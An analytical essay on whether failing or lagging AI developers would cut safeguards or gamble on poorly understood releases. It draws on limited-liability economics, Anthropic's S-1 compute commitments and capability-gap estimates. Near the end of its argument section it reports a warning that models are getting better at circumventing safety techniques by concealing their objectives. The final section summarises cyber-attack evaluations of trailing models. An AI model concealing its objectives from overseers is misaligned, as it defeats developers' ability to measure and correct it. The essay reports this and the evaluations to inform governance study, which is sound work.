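# Failing or falling-behind AI companies and the incentive to gamble on safety

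## How an AI company can fail, and who bears the loss

An AI company can run out of money, sell itself to a stronger company, or fall too far behind its rivals to catch up. AI governance researchers ask what such a company would do shortly before it fails. It might weaken its safeguards (the tests, training, filters, monitoring, security and release delays that make an AI system less likely to do harm). Or it might release a system that its own engineers poorly understand, hoping for a success large enough to save it. Economists call this second choice gambling for resurrection, which means taking a bet that is bad on average because only a lucky result would save the gambler. The phrase became common in writing about the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when insolvent lenders put insured deposits into long-shot investments.

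The worry is greatest for frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest current capability, because their systems could do more damage than the companies could pay for. The worry rests on a feature of company law.

### Limited liability and the order of payment

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose only what they invested in a company. Someone who invests $1,000 in a company that later owes billions loses the $1,000, but the company's lenders and the people its products injured ordinarily can't take that person's savings. Investors would fund far fewer expensive projects without this rule, but it means that other people bear any losses beyond what shareholders invested.

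Who bears the loss when an AI company fails depends on the order of payment. When a company closes and sells its assets, lenders with collateral have first claim on the proceeds from that collateral. Next come unsecured creditors, including suppliers, landlords, bondholders, and people who have won damages in court. Preferred shareholders follow. In a startup, these are mostly venture investors, whose shares entitle them to a fixed sum, often the amount they paid, before ordinary shareholders get anything. Founders and employees mostly hold ordinary shares, so they get whatever remains.

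Write V for the value of the company and D for its fixed claims, meaning what it must pay before shareholders get anything. If V is larger than D, the shareholders together receive V − D. If V is smaller they receive nothing, and limited liability stops the creditors from billing them for the difference. A share therefore pays its portion of

max(0, V − D).

Suppose a company owes $100 million. If it is worth $150 million, the shareholders get $50 million. If it is worth $99 million, the shareholders get nothing and the creditors lose $1 million. If it is worth $10 million, the shareholders still get nothing, but the creditors lose $90 million. The shareholders therefore have no financial reason to prefer the smaller loss. Ordinary shareholders, such as founders and staff, reach zero even earlier if preferred shareholders are paid first. With $40 million of preferred claims, they get nothing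 until the company is worth more than $140 million.

Damages for harm work the same way. If an AI system does $1 billion of harm and its developer is worth $150 million, the victims can recover at most $150 million, and they have to share it with the other creditors. Insurance could fill some of the gap, but *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warned in its October 2026 share prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The public would bear the losses that the company and its insurers could not cover. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and no court could arrange compensation for harm on that scale.

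### Why computing contracts act like debt

A frontier developer's largest fixed obligations may be its commitments to buy computing, rather than its loans. Training and running AI models takes enormous numbers of specialized chips, which developers reserve years ahead. Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion in future years, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to its amended filing of November 2, 2026 (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Fortune, 2026). An amendment eight days later put the figure at $900.9 billion, with payments running to 2045 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

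Many of these contracts oblige Anthropic to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," the company wrote in an earlier draft of the prospectus, which Reuters described in KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Its agreement with Amazon has similar terms, and neither side can cancel its equipment leases with Broadcom except after a default. Anthropic would still owe these payments if customers left, just as it would still owe interest on a loan. By contrast, it can leave most of its arrangements with Elon Musk's xAI, worth up to $84.5 billion, on 90 days' notice.

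These commitments are only partly comparable to debt. About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion belongs to agreements that a party may still terminate, or that depend on conditions such as the supplier finding finance, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). That leaves some $682 billion on firmer terms. The more important difference is that a borrower has already received the lender's money, whereas Anthropic will get chips and data centers in return for its payments. Strictly, D should include only the amount by which the promised payments exceed what the capacity is worth when it arrives, either to Anthropic or to someone willing to take it over. While computing power is scarce, that excess may be small or even negative. In a slump it would grow, because Anthropic's revenue would fall while other AI companies had spare chips.

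Although the total is huge, Anthropic is far from financial distress, the state in which a company may be unable to meet its fixed claims. Of the $895.4 billion, $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. On that date, Anthropic had $146.6 billion of liquidity, including an available credit line. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, an annual pace of about $68 billion. In November, investors bought 1.127 billion shares in its initial public offering at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in all (Anthropic, 2026).

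The payments do increase over time. Radar Digital's figures put them at $447.5 billion in total before the end of 2030, which works out at roughly $116 billion a year from October 2027. Revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, and two more quarters of similar growth would take it above $116 billion a year, but revenue also has to cover salaries and other expenses. A long stall in revenue growth would leave a shortfall.

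Developers accept this exposure because the alternative is expensive too. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computing power under short-term commitments, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts, according to Rijo's (2026) account of the filing in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a conference in December 2025 that a company that reserves too little capacity loses customers to competitors, while one that reserves too much may not earn enough to pay for it. He said Anthropic plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, one it expects to beat about nine times in ten.

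If a developer with contracts like these failed, the loss would spread well beyond its own investors. A separate financing vehicle bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. It carries about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Broadcom's shareholders and the vehicle's lenders could therefore lose money if Anthropic can't pay, although they have no vote on how it tests its models.

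### Insolvency, sale and a lost race

The word "failing" covers situations that differ in who makes the decisions and what those people can lose.

A company is insolvent when it cannot pay its fixed claims as they fall due, or when its value (V) has dropped below its debts (D). Until it defaults or files for bankruptcy, the board and managers still run it, even if the shareholders who elected the board have nothing left to protect. After that, lenders can seize collateral, and in a bankruptcy a court supervises the large decisions. Character.AI, a chatbot company, entered bankruptcy in October 2026. Investors lose their stake, and creditors lose part of what the company owes them. Founders lose their shares, their jobs and control of what they built, but they keep their reputations, good or bad, and must rely on them to find their next backers.

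A struggling AI company often sells itself to a stronger one before it becomes insolvent. The board negotiates, the shareholders vote, and large preferred investors often hold a veto. A price that repays those investors can leave founders and staff with very little unless the buyer offers them jobs and retention pay. After the deal closes, the buyer decides about safeguards. If it absorbs the developer into its own business, all its assets can be used to pay damages. If it keeps the developer as a separate subsidiary, the buyer has limited liability as a shareholder and can ordinarily lose little beyond its investment and its reputation.

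The buyer may also be a company the developer already depends on. Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are each its investor, customer, cloud provider, distributor and competitor, and that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. If Anthropic fell behind on payments, the supplier deciding whether to demand them could be a rival with an interest in buying it.

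A company can also lose the race for good while it still has plenty of money. The leader is the developer with the most capable models, and a laggard is one that trails it. A laggard may pay all its bills and still conclude that it will never catch up. It then loses the race prize, the extra value a developer expects from reaching some level of capability first. No formal event marks this loss, and no creditor or court steps in. The founders and board keep making the decisions, and investors can complain or sell their shares.

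Even very rich companies can have this fear. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's cash at $131 billion and read the prospectus to mean that the business will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to automate AI research. For a company in that position, V is far above D, so its shareholders would bear most ordinary losses themselves. A motive to gamble would have to come mainly from the size of the race prize or from the founders' wish to shape how AI develops. Limited liability would matter only if the harm exceeded everything the company had.

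All this assumes that the decision-makers have the same payoff as the shareholders. In a typical startup they roughly do, since founders and venture investors fill the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a different arrangement. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. A trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake, generally elects a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Neither the trust's stock nor the special share gives any right to profits, though the founders also own shares that do.

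The trustees would therefore gain nothing if a gamble paid off. It is less clear how much that would restrain the company in a crisis, because in Mowshowitz's reading the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

### What safeguards cost

Safeguards take time, computing power and staff, and they reduce sales. A developer under pressure is short of all four, so it has a reason to cut safeguards.

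Time may be the most expensive part of safety work. During each week of testing before a release, a competitor may be selling a better model. If a one-month delay set Anthropic's whole growth path back by a month, it would cost the company about 12% of a quarter's revenue at its third-quarter growth rate, or roughly $2 billion at the third-quarter revenue level. Delaying one model should cost less, since the older models would keep selling.

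Developers use computing power to test models before release and monitor them afterwards, which often means running one model to check the output of another. A developer with idle chips could do this cheaply, but one that has run short must either buy more computing power at the high short-term price or turn away paying customers.

Looking for a model's failures takes researchers away from making the next model more capable, and few people can do either job well. Anthropic reported in its prospectus that its models increasingly do its research, including safety research, which moves part of the expense from salaries to computing. It also warned that misaligned behavior by those models, meaning behavior that conflicts with what their developers intend, could undermine that research.

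A developer loses sales when its filters block legitimate requests along with dangerous ones, when it turns customers down, and when its contracts limit how customers can use its models. Anthropic refused to give the US government permission to use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said that he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases.

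A developer cannot easily pass these costs on to customers when rivals are cutting prices. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Customers can also move to open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, often for less. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) described how Anthropic and OpenAI faced pressure to keep improving their models to justify their valuations as both prepared to go public.

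### Saving money and placing a bet

An AI developer can lower its standards to save on salaries, as when it dismisses its testing team, or to overtake the leader, as when it releases a model it barely understands.

Cutting a safeguard almost certainly saves a little money now, while the added danger may go unnoticed for years. In the share payoff, the cut raises V slightly in most futures and lowers it badly in a few. Limited liability makes the cut more tempting, but a company short of cash might make it even if its owners had to pay for every dollar of harm. If nobody will lend it money, it cannot pay for even a worthwhile test.

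Releasing a poorly understood system in the hope of a large win widens the range of possible values of V in both directions, because the release might rescue the company, flop, or do serious harm. This gamble becomes attractive when the company is close to insolvency, because shareholders keep the gains while much of the loss falls on creditors or outsiders. Financial economists call raising a company's risk in this way risk-shifting. A developer that has lost its engineers and chips can still skip tests on its existing products, but it may have no new system to release that could save it.

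Evidence that companies in trouble cut costs is therefore weak evidence that they gamble, and vice versa. An airline that postpones maintenance when money is tight might still never stake its future on an untested aircraft. A player who takes a long shot when trailing in a laboratory game is gambling but saves no money. An AI company can do both at once, since releasing a model a month early also means skipping a month of testing. Its spending offers some clue to its motive. A company that is only saving money will usually cut its research budget along with its safeguards, while one that is gambling will protect the new model's budget and take the money from elsewhere.

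## The case that a failing developer would gamble

If a developer expects to fail even when it behaves carefully, its shareholders have little reason to want it to. They get nothing whether it closes in an orderly way or after a disaster, so only the outcomes in which it survives matter to them. In the 1970s economists worked out what this incentive means for lenders, and in the 1980s what it means for accident victims.

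### Shifting risk onto lenders

In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) asked why nobody runs a large company by putting in a little of their own money and borrowing the rest. Part of their answer was that lenders would refuse, because someone who has put $10,000 into a business that borrows $100 million has a strong incentive to choose projects with a huge payoff and a very low chance of success. The owner keeps most of the gain if the project works, while the creditors bear most of the loss if it fails. Jensen and Meckling compared this to playing poker with borrowed money while risking only a small stake of one's own.

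In their model, a single owner runs the company and can choose between two projects. Both cost the same and have the same market value, but the results of project 2 vary more. The owner first sells bonds that promise a fixed sum, then picks a project. The shares work like a call option, which is a right to buy something later at a price fixed today, because shareholders can buy the company back from its lenders by repaying the debt. An option is worth more when the value of the underlying asset varies more, because the holder gains if the value is high and can decline to buy if it is low. Project 2 therefore makes the shares worth more. Since the company as a whole is worth the same either way, the bonds must be worth less, and an owner who promised project 1 and then switches has taken money from the bondholders.

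The owner may even prefer a project that makes the whole company worth less. Write S, B and V for the values of the shares, the bonds and the company under each project. Then

S₂ − S₁ = (B₁ − B₂) − (V₁ − V₂).

The shareholders gain whatever the lenders lose, minus the value that the worse project destroys.

Lenders who expect the switch can protect themselves by paying only what the bonds are worth under project 2, which leaves the owner bearing the cost. This helps lenders who anticipated trouble when they signed. It does much less for those who lent to a healthy company that later got into difficulty, or for a supplier whose computing contract runs for nearly two decades. Lenders also write covenants, contract terms that restrict the borrower's conduct, but Jensen and Meckling thought complete protection would require rules so detailed that the lenders would almost be managing the company.

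Eugene Fama and Merton Miller had judged the conflict between shareholders and lenders probably unimportant in practice, because an investment that raises a company's value by more than it costs generally helps the lenders too. Jensen and Meckling replied that this was an empirical question. Fama and Miller's point seems right for a company with plenty of good projects, but a failing developer may not have any.

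Debt can also discourage spending on safeguards. Jensen and Meckling credit Stewart Myers with the observation that a company in debt may turn down profitable investments because the benefit would go to its lenders. Suppose a developer owes $20 billion and is worth $18 billion, and $0.5 billion of security work would raise its value to $19 billion. The work is worth doing, but shareholders who put up the money would get none of it back.

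### Harm the company could never pay for

Lenders can at least negotiate with the developer. The people its AI system harms may have no contract with it, so they can't charge for the risk or set conditions. They have to rely on the courts, which can collect only what the company has.

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyzed injurers who are judgment-proof, or unable to pay the damages a court could award. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as a liability of $30,000. Shavell illustrated two conclusions with an electric utility that has $100 million in assets. The utility might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, even though it would not build the plant if it had to pay for those losses. It might then spend too little on running the plant safely.

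In the model, an injurer spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The best level of care for society minimizes

x + p(x)h.

Suppose an injurer's assets, y, are less than the harm it could cause, h. If it cares only about average results, it minimizes x + p(x)y, where x is its spending on care and p(x) is the probability of an accident. The smaller y is, the less it gains from spending on care. Shavell proved that under strict liability, where injurers must pay for harm whether or not they were careless, those with few enough assets take no care at all, and above that point care rises with assets. A negligence rule gives a stronger incentive because an injurer who takes proper care owes nothing, but injurers with very few assets are still careless.

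Suppose a developer could spend $0.5 billion on tests that cut the chance of a $500 billion disaster by one percentage point. The tests would save outsiders $5 billion on average, ten times what they cost. If the developer's shares are worth $60 billion and a disaster would wipe them out, the tests save shareholders $0.6 billion on average, so a company run purely for its shareholders would buy them. If the shares are worth $40 billion, the tests save shareholders only $0.4 billion, and the company would skip them. If the shares are worthless, the tests save shareholders nothing, and the company wouldn't pay for them at any price.

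Disasters on that scale have precedents. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) cited estimates of $125 billion in damages from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion in costs to the United States from the coronavirus pandemic. He argued that AI could contribute to a disaster worse than either, and that probably no single AI company could pay for it.

Voluntary insurance is unlikely to close the gap. If Shavell's injurer with $30,000 bought full insurance against a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium would cover losses the injurer would not otherwise have to bear. In his model, an injurer who is indifferent to risk and owns less than the possible harm buys no insurance.

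### A worked example

A hypothetical developer facing both problems owes its creditors a fixed $20 billion. If it continues safely, it will be worth $18 billion, all of which will go to its creditors, leaving its shareholders with nothing. Alternatively, it can rush out a system that it poorly understands.

| | Chance | Company's value | Shareholders get | Creditors get | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
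| Release succeeds | 10% | 100 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Release flops | 85% | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Release causes a disaster | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Average of the release | | 14.25 | 8 | 6.25 | 25 |
| Safe continuation | | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |

The shareholders gain 8 on average, so they want the release. Creditors lose 11.75, and outsiders suffer expected harm of 25 and recover nothing, because the disaster destroys the company. The release is a bad bet even for the company as a whole, whose expected value falls by 3.75. Jensen and Meckling's equation gives the same answer. Of the 11.75 that creditors lose, the release destroys 3.75 and shareholders collect the remaining 8.

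These shareholders get the same payoff from a flop as from a disaster. If a month of testing could turn every disaster into a flop, it would spare outsiders the whole loss of 25, but the shareholders would gain nothing and wouldn't pay for it. If the delay also cut the chance of success from 10% to 9%, they would expect to lose 0.8 and would oppose the testing.

Shareholders of a developer worth 80, with the same fixed claims, would refuse the release. Success would again add 82 to the developer's value, a flop would subtract 13, and a disaster would destroy everything. Its shares are worth 60 if it continues safely. With the release, they would be worth 142 after a success, 47 after a flop and nothing after a disaster, which averages 54.15. The shareholders would therefore lose 5.85 on average.

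The shareholders refuse because they have 60 of their own to lose. They don't consider the harm of 500 to outsiders, and would still refuse if the disaster destroyed the company without hurting anyone else. If success added 150 instead of 82, their shares would be worth 60.95 on average and they would accept the gamble, even though the expected harm to outsiders would still be 25. Having money at stake therefore protects outsiders only from bets that are also bad for the shareholders.

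### When the gamble pays

The example follows a simple rule. Let V₀ be the company's value if it continues safely and D its fixed claims. Suppose the release succeeds with probability p and makes the company worth W, which is more than D, and that any other result leaves the shares worthless. Shareholders prefer the release when

p(W − D) > max(0, V₀ − D).

The left side is what the shareholders can expect to win, and the right side is what they give up. Once V₀ is at or below D, they give up nothing, so any chance of success is enough. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the release in the example would still be worth $80 million to them. The condition includes neither the probability of a disaster nor the size of the harm, although a more likely disaster may reduce the chance of success.

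The incentive to gamble starts before a company is insolvent. If the company owes fixed claims of 20 and considers the same release (+82, −13 or total loss), shareholders prefer to gamble whenever the company is worth less than about 29. At 29, they still have about 9 to lose.

Careful companies can get lucky too, but the example treats 18 as a certainty. Suppose instead that safe continuation has an even chance of leaving the company worth 36 or nothing. The average is still 18, but the shares are now worth 8, the same as with the hasty release. Valuations of AI companies can swing widely, so a struggling developer's shareholders may do as well by waiting for the market to improve as by taking a dangerous shortcut. Waiting becomes less valuable as the payment date approaches. The case that a developer would gamble is therefore strongest when it has a large bill due soon and nobody willing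 to finance it.

### A race can take the place of debt

Even a developer with no debts can have little to lose if it expects a rival to capture the whole market. Suppose it will be worth 2 if it continues safely, roughly what its chips and offices would fetch. A hasty release has a 10% chance of putting it ahead and making it worth 80, an 85% chance of leaving it worth 1, and a 5% chance of the same disaster as before. The release is worth 8.85 on average, so the shareholders choose it.

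Their position is much like that of the indebted company's shareholders, but the losses fall on different people. The indebted company's creditors would lose so much from a release that they could pay the shareholders to prevent it. If they gave the shareholders 9 to continue safely, they would keep 9 themselves instead of 6.25, and both groups would be better off. The laggard has no creditors with a reason to make such an offer, because its gamble raises the value of the company at the expense of the public and the rival. Much of the 80 may also be business taken from that rival, in which case society gains far less from a success than the winner does.

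Cash savings restrain the laggard less than one might expect. If a flop leaves those savings untouched, they are at risk only in the 5% of cases that end in disaster. With these numbers, shareholders would prefer to continue safely only if the laggard had savings of more than 137.

Anthropic seems to believe that winning the AI race would bring a large reward, if Mowshowitz has read its prospectus correctly. Friedman lists market share and easier access to capital among the likely rewards of being first. A developer that falls behind may therefore also find it harder to refinance its debt.

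The researcher Carl Shulman made a similar argument on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2025, in a discussion of Nate Sharpe's essay *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, had denied that AI companies face a trap in which each gains by being reckless. He wrote that an unsafe system that destroyed the world would kill its makers too, and that a catastrophic failure would wipe out billions of dollars of their equity. He therefore thought that each company, in weighing its own interests, already took into account much of the harm to the public.

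Shulman answered that a company counts only the risk it adds to what its competitors are already creating, while a small lead can make an enormous difference to its prospects. "For companies it can be huge profits vs bankruptcy," he wrote. A developer whose models are a few months behind might lose money on every sale while its competitors earn margins of 50%. It would then have a strong motive to add a little to global risk if that kept it in business. Shulman gave these margins as an illustration and cited no company's accounts.

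Barnett's point about equity barely applies to a company whose equity is almost worthless. His point about survival is harder to dismiss, because limited liability does not reduce what founders lose if they die. Shulman replied that a founder who thinks rivals are at least as dangerous will expect to be "just as dead either way". If rivals already create a 10% chance of catastrophe and the founder's haste adds half a percentage point, the founder weighs only that half point against saving the company. The next developer then treats the higher total as its baseline and adds its own risk. This reasoning also applies to rich companies, though a company facing bankruptcy has more to gain from the extra risk.

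### What the argument assumes

The argument holds only if the people making the decision want what shareholders want. Jensen and Meckling's owner-manager holds all the shares, but salaried executives do not. Jensen and Meckling noted that managers may avoid actions that make bankruptcy more likely, even ones shareholders would favor, if their skills are specific to the company or they would struggle to find another job. Fear of losing their jobs makes executives cautious while caution can still save the company. If the company is going to fail without a gamble, caution won't save their jobs, and the same fear pushes them toward gambling.

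Founders may want to gamble even while the company can still pay its debts. Suppose a developer is worth 45, owes creditors 20, and must pay preferred investors 30 before ordinary shareholders get anything. If the company continues safely, the preferred investors get the remaining 25 and the founders' ordinary shares are worthless. The same release would give ordinary shareholders 7.7 on average, mostly at the expense of the preferred investors, whose expected payout would fall to 13.2. Those investors would have a strong reason to veto it. The argument is even weaker where people with no financial stake choose most of the directors, as at Anthropic, although those directors could still want the company to survive for other reasons.

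Directors who care about the public would count the expected harm of 25, but only if they believed the 5% estimate. Nobody can measure that probability well for a poorly understood system, and people whose company depends on a release can persuade themselves that it is much lower. The probability may also become harder to measure. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its ability to measure its models' alignment might decline because the models had become better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives.

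Success must also be possible, and it must make the company worth more than it owes. A release that could make the company worth 100 does nothing for shareholders if it owes 120. Customers must also be willing to buy from a company that might not exist next year. Jensen and Meckling gave the example of computer makers, whose buyers depend on years of maintenance and software development, so fear of bankruptcy reduces demand. A business that builds its products on an AI developer's models has the same reason to avoid one that might fail.

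Finally, the company must be able to carry out the release. Training a new frontier model takes months of computing power and enough remaining staff to do the work. A developer that has trained a model but not finished testing it needs much less, perhaps only enough chips to serve the first customers. The most worrying case is therefore a company with a capable, partly tested model and no money to train another.

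## The case that a failing developer would be too weak or too constrained to gamble

A failing developer may want to gamble on safety but be unable to. Releasing a risky system takes money, chips, engineers and customers, and a company close to failure is losing all of them. Its managers may have more to lose than its shareholders, and its model may be too weak to do much damage. On this view, most failing AI companies will run out of money or sell themselves without endangering anyone.

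### Money and chips

The most ambitious gamble is to train a new frontier model, which a company can't do if nobody will lend to it or rent it chips. *Elon Musk warns more than 200 AI cloud companies face 'guppy-level death'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports Musk's view that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centers. Musk was writing mainly about neoclouds, which borrow to buy chips and then rent them to AI developers. He had an interest in the comparison, because SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had borrowed $40 billion and has outside revenue from its Starlink satellites. CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, replied that lenders distinguish speculative projects from companies with signed contracts and creditworthy customers. A failing developer is not very creditworthy, either as a borrower or as a neocloud's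 customer.

A cloud company is probably more willing to cut off a customer that can't pay when computing power is scarce, because it can rent the same chips to someone else straight away. In a slump it may have no other customer for them, and it may have debts of its own. CoreWeave owed $35.6 billion at the end of June 2026 and held $5.5 billion in cash. By October, the price of insuring its debt implied a chance of more than 60% that it would default within five years. A supplier in that position might accept late payment from a struggling developer, since idle chips would earn nothing. Suppliers therefore probably restrain developers least in a slump, when developers are most likely to fail.

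These limits matter much less for a model that already exists, since customers' payments can cover part of the cost of serving them. A developer needs almost no chips to publish the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), because other people run the model on their own hardware. No lender or cloud company can reverse the release once people have downloaded the files. Giving a model away brings in little revenue, so shareholders would want it only if they thought it might attract new investors or a buyer.

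### Staff, customers and buyers

Skilled employees tend to leave a company before it fails. *Talent in Distressed Firms* (Baghai, Silva and colleagues, 2021) matched Swedish employment records with the scores young men received in tests and interviews at military enlistment. Workers with the highest scores were 65% more likely than the average worker to leave as their company approached distress. Swedish law generally makes companies lay off their newest staff first, and the most able workers were more likely to leave before their turn. When sudden currency movements hurt exporters, the most able workers became more likely to leave only if the exporter was heavily in debt, which suggests that financial distress itself drove them out.

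A failing company also has trouble replacing the staff it loses. *Boarding a Sinking Ship?* (Brown and Matsa, 2012) studied job postings by forty large financial companies during the crisis of 2008 and 2009. For each 10-percentage-point rise in a company's probability of default, about 20% fewer people applied for a given job, even though the company advertised higher pay. At that rate, a company whose probability of default rose by 30 points would lose about half its applicants.

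These losses would hamper a long training run more than a quick release. If 10% of average workers left in a year and the best people left at a rate 65% higher, the company would still keep about five-sixths of its best people. AI researchers might leave faster, since rivals compete for them and shares in a failing company give them little reason to stay. But the people who test models can also find new jobs. If they leave, the company can still release a model they hadn't finished testing, and it will have fewer people who could explain why it shouldn't.

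Business customers may avoid a developer involved in scandals, as well as one that might fail. It is uncertain how strongly they react to financial trouble. Brown and Matsa cite research on used cars, whose owners depend on the manufacturer for years. A 10-percentage-point rise in the manufacturer's probability of default lowered the price of a used car by only $68, or 0.5%. Customers who can easily switch to another AI model may worry even less about their supplier's survival.

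The hope of selling the company may restrain shareholders more. A buyer will usually pay less for a developer with open lawsuits, because the buyer may have to pay the damages. In the earlier example, the developer owed $20 billion, and a hasty release gave its shareholders $8 billion on average. If a buyer would pay more than $28 billion for the company without the release, the shareholders would get more by selling. Rich companies make deals on this scale. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported that SpaceX had agreed to buy Cursor, which makes an AI coding platform, for $60 billion, and that Meta had invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI. But a laggard with an ordinary model may have nothing such a buyer needs.

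A buyer can also lower its offer only for problems it finds. A rushed release that attracts millions of users might raise the sale price, and the harm might be discovered only after the deal closes.

### What managers stand to lose

Managers have careers that outlast the company. An executive who closes or sells a developer responsibly can expect other offers, and demand for such people is high. Meta's deal with Scale AI, for example, also brought in Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. An executive whose company released a model that caused a disaster might never run a company again. Limited liability protects managers as shareholders, but it doesn't shield them from lawsuits or prosecution over their own acts, such as lying about test results. Companies often promise to cover their managers' legal costs, but a bankrupt company may be unable to.

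This restraint is much weaker for managers who own more shares. The same release has a 5% chance of disaster, and this example assumes that a flop would hurt a manager's reputation no more than an orderly closure would. An employed executive with 0.01% of the shares would gain $800,000 on average, so the release is a bad bet for that executive if they would pay more than $16 million to avoid responsibility for a disaster. A founder with 20% of the shares would gain $1.6 billion on average, which raises that threshold to $32 billion.

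That exaggerates the founder's temptation, since few people value their sixteenth billion as much as their first. Still, the risk of lawsuits and career damage seems likely to deter employed executives much more than founders, and founders often make the decisions in a young company. Managers may also expect to escape blame if the harm would appear years later or be hard to trace to their model.

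### Whether reckless companies are incompetent

A company careless enough to skip important tests might also be too badly run to build anything dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this idea in *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, arguing that cutting corners is often competitive because it gets a product to market sooner and more cheaply. Their examples are Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing, whose management knew about flaws in the 737 MAX's flight control system and played them down. The 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Both companies are still among the largest in competitive industries, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't think it's obvious that their corporate cultures have made them less competitive, even after huge settlements and damage to their brands.

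The Volkswagen and Boeing cases are good evidence that a reckless company can also be capable. They are weaker evidence about failing companies, because both companies could pay their engineers and suppliers throughout. Companies that cut corners and then collapsed are also less likely to come to mind as examples.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point to xAI, which won a US Department of Defense contract in July 2025 while the most advanced version of its Grok chatbot was still identifying itself as Adolf Hitler. In August 2026, according to Axios, Grok 4.6 scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max on a closely watched index of AI capability. The scandal evidently didn't drive away every important customer or keep xAI from catching up, although by then it had SpaceX's money.

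### How far behind the laggards are

Even a competent laggard has a weaker model than the leader, so its gamble might do less harm. How much less depends partly on the size of the gap. Researchers usually express the gap as the time since the best closed models (those kept on their developers' own systems) reached the score that the laggard's model gets now.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October on the research group Epoch AI's index of general capability, against 169 for the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index rises by 14 points a year. At that rate, a 3-point gap is about two and a half months of progress.

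Other researchers have focused on open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses a different general index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, by the team behind the WeirdML AI benchmark, combines results from 17 tests and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

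| Trailing model | Date of estimate | Time behind the best closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | about 2.5 months | Mantell and Stewart |
| Best open-weight model (Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro) | December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Best American open-weight model (Amazon's Ergo) | December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Best open-weight model on cybersecurity (Z.ai's GLM-5.3) | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
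| Open-weight models, public tests | mid-2026 | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open-weight models, private tests | mid-2026 | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The longer estimates from private tests may be closer to the truth, because developers can train their models, deliberately or not, on public questions. But to keep their questions secret, researchers often run open-weight models through outside hosts, where a faulty setup can lower the scores. Estimates also vary by test for a single model. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier overall. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute found that DeepSeek V4 Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier on cybersecurity. The institute also found that the cybersecurity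 gap had narrowed since 2025, whereas the WeirdML team found that the general gap had grown since January 2025.

All these estimates leave out models that the leaders have not released. In August 2026, Axios reported that the leading companies had more capable systems in reserve, including some considered too sensitive for the public. A laggard is further behind those systems than the table suggests.

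Even so, a gap of three to ten months means that if a capability worries the leader today, a laggard will probably have it within a year. The leader can use those months to build filters and warn the people most at risk. But if it holds its model back for longer than the gap, a laggard may release the capability first, perhaps without filters.

The British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, a model some months behind the best, on a simulated attack on a corporate network (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six or seven out of ten for the best models. An attacker who can keep trying may need only one success, although failed attempts on a real network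 could alert its defenders, which the simulation did not include.

Kimi K3 did much worse at turning software flaws into working attacks. It gained full control of the target program in none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. So in July 2026, a model that was behind was still much less capable of the hardest kinds of harm.

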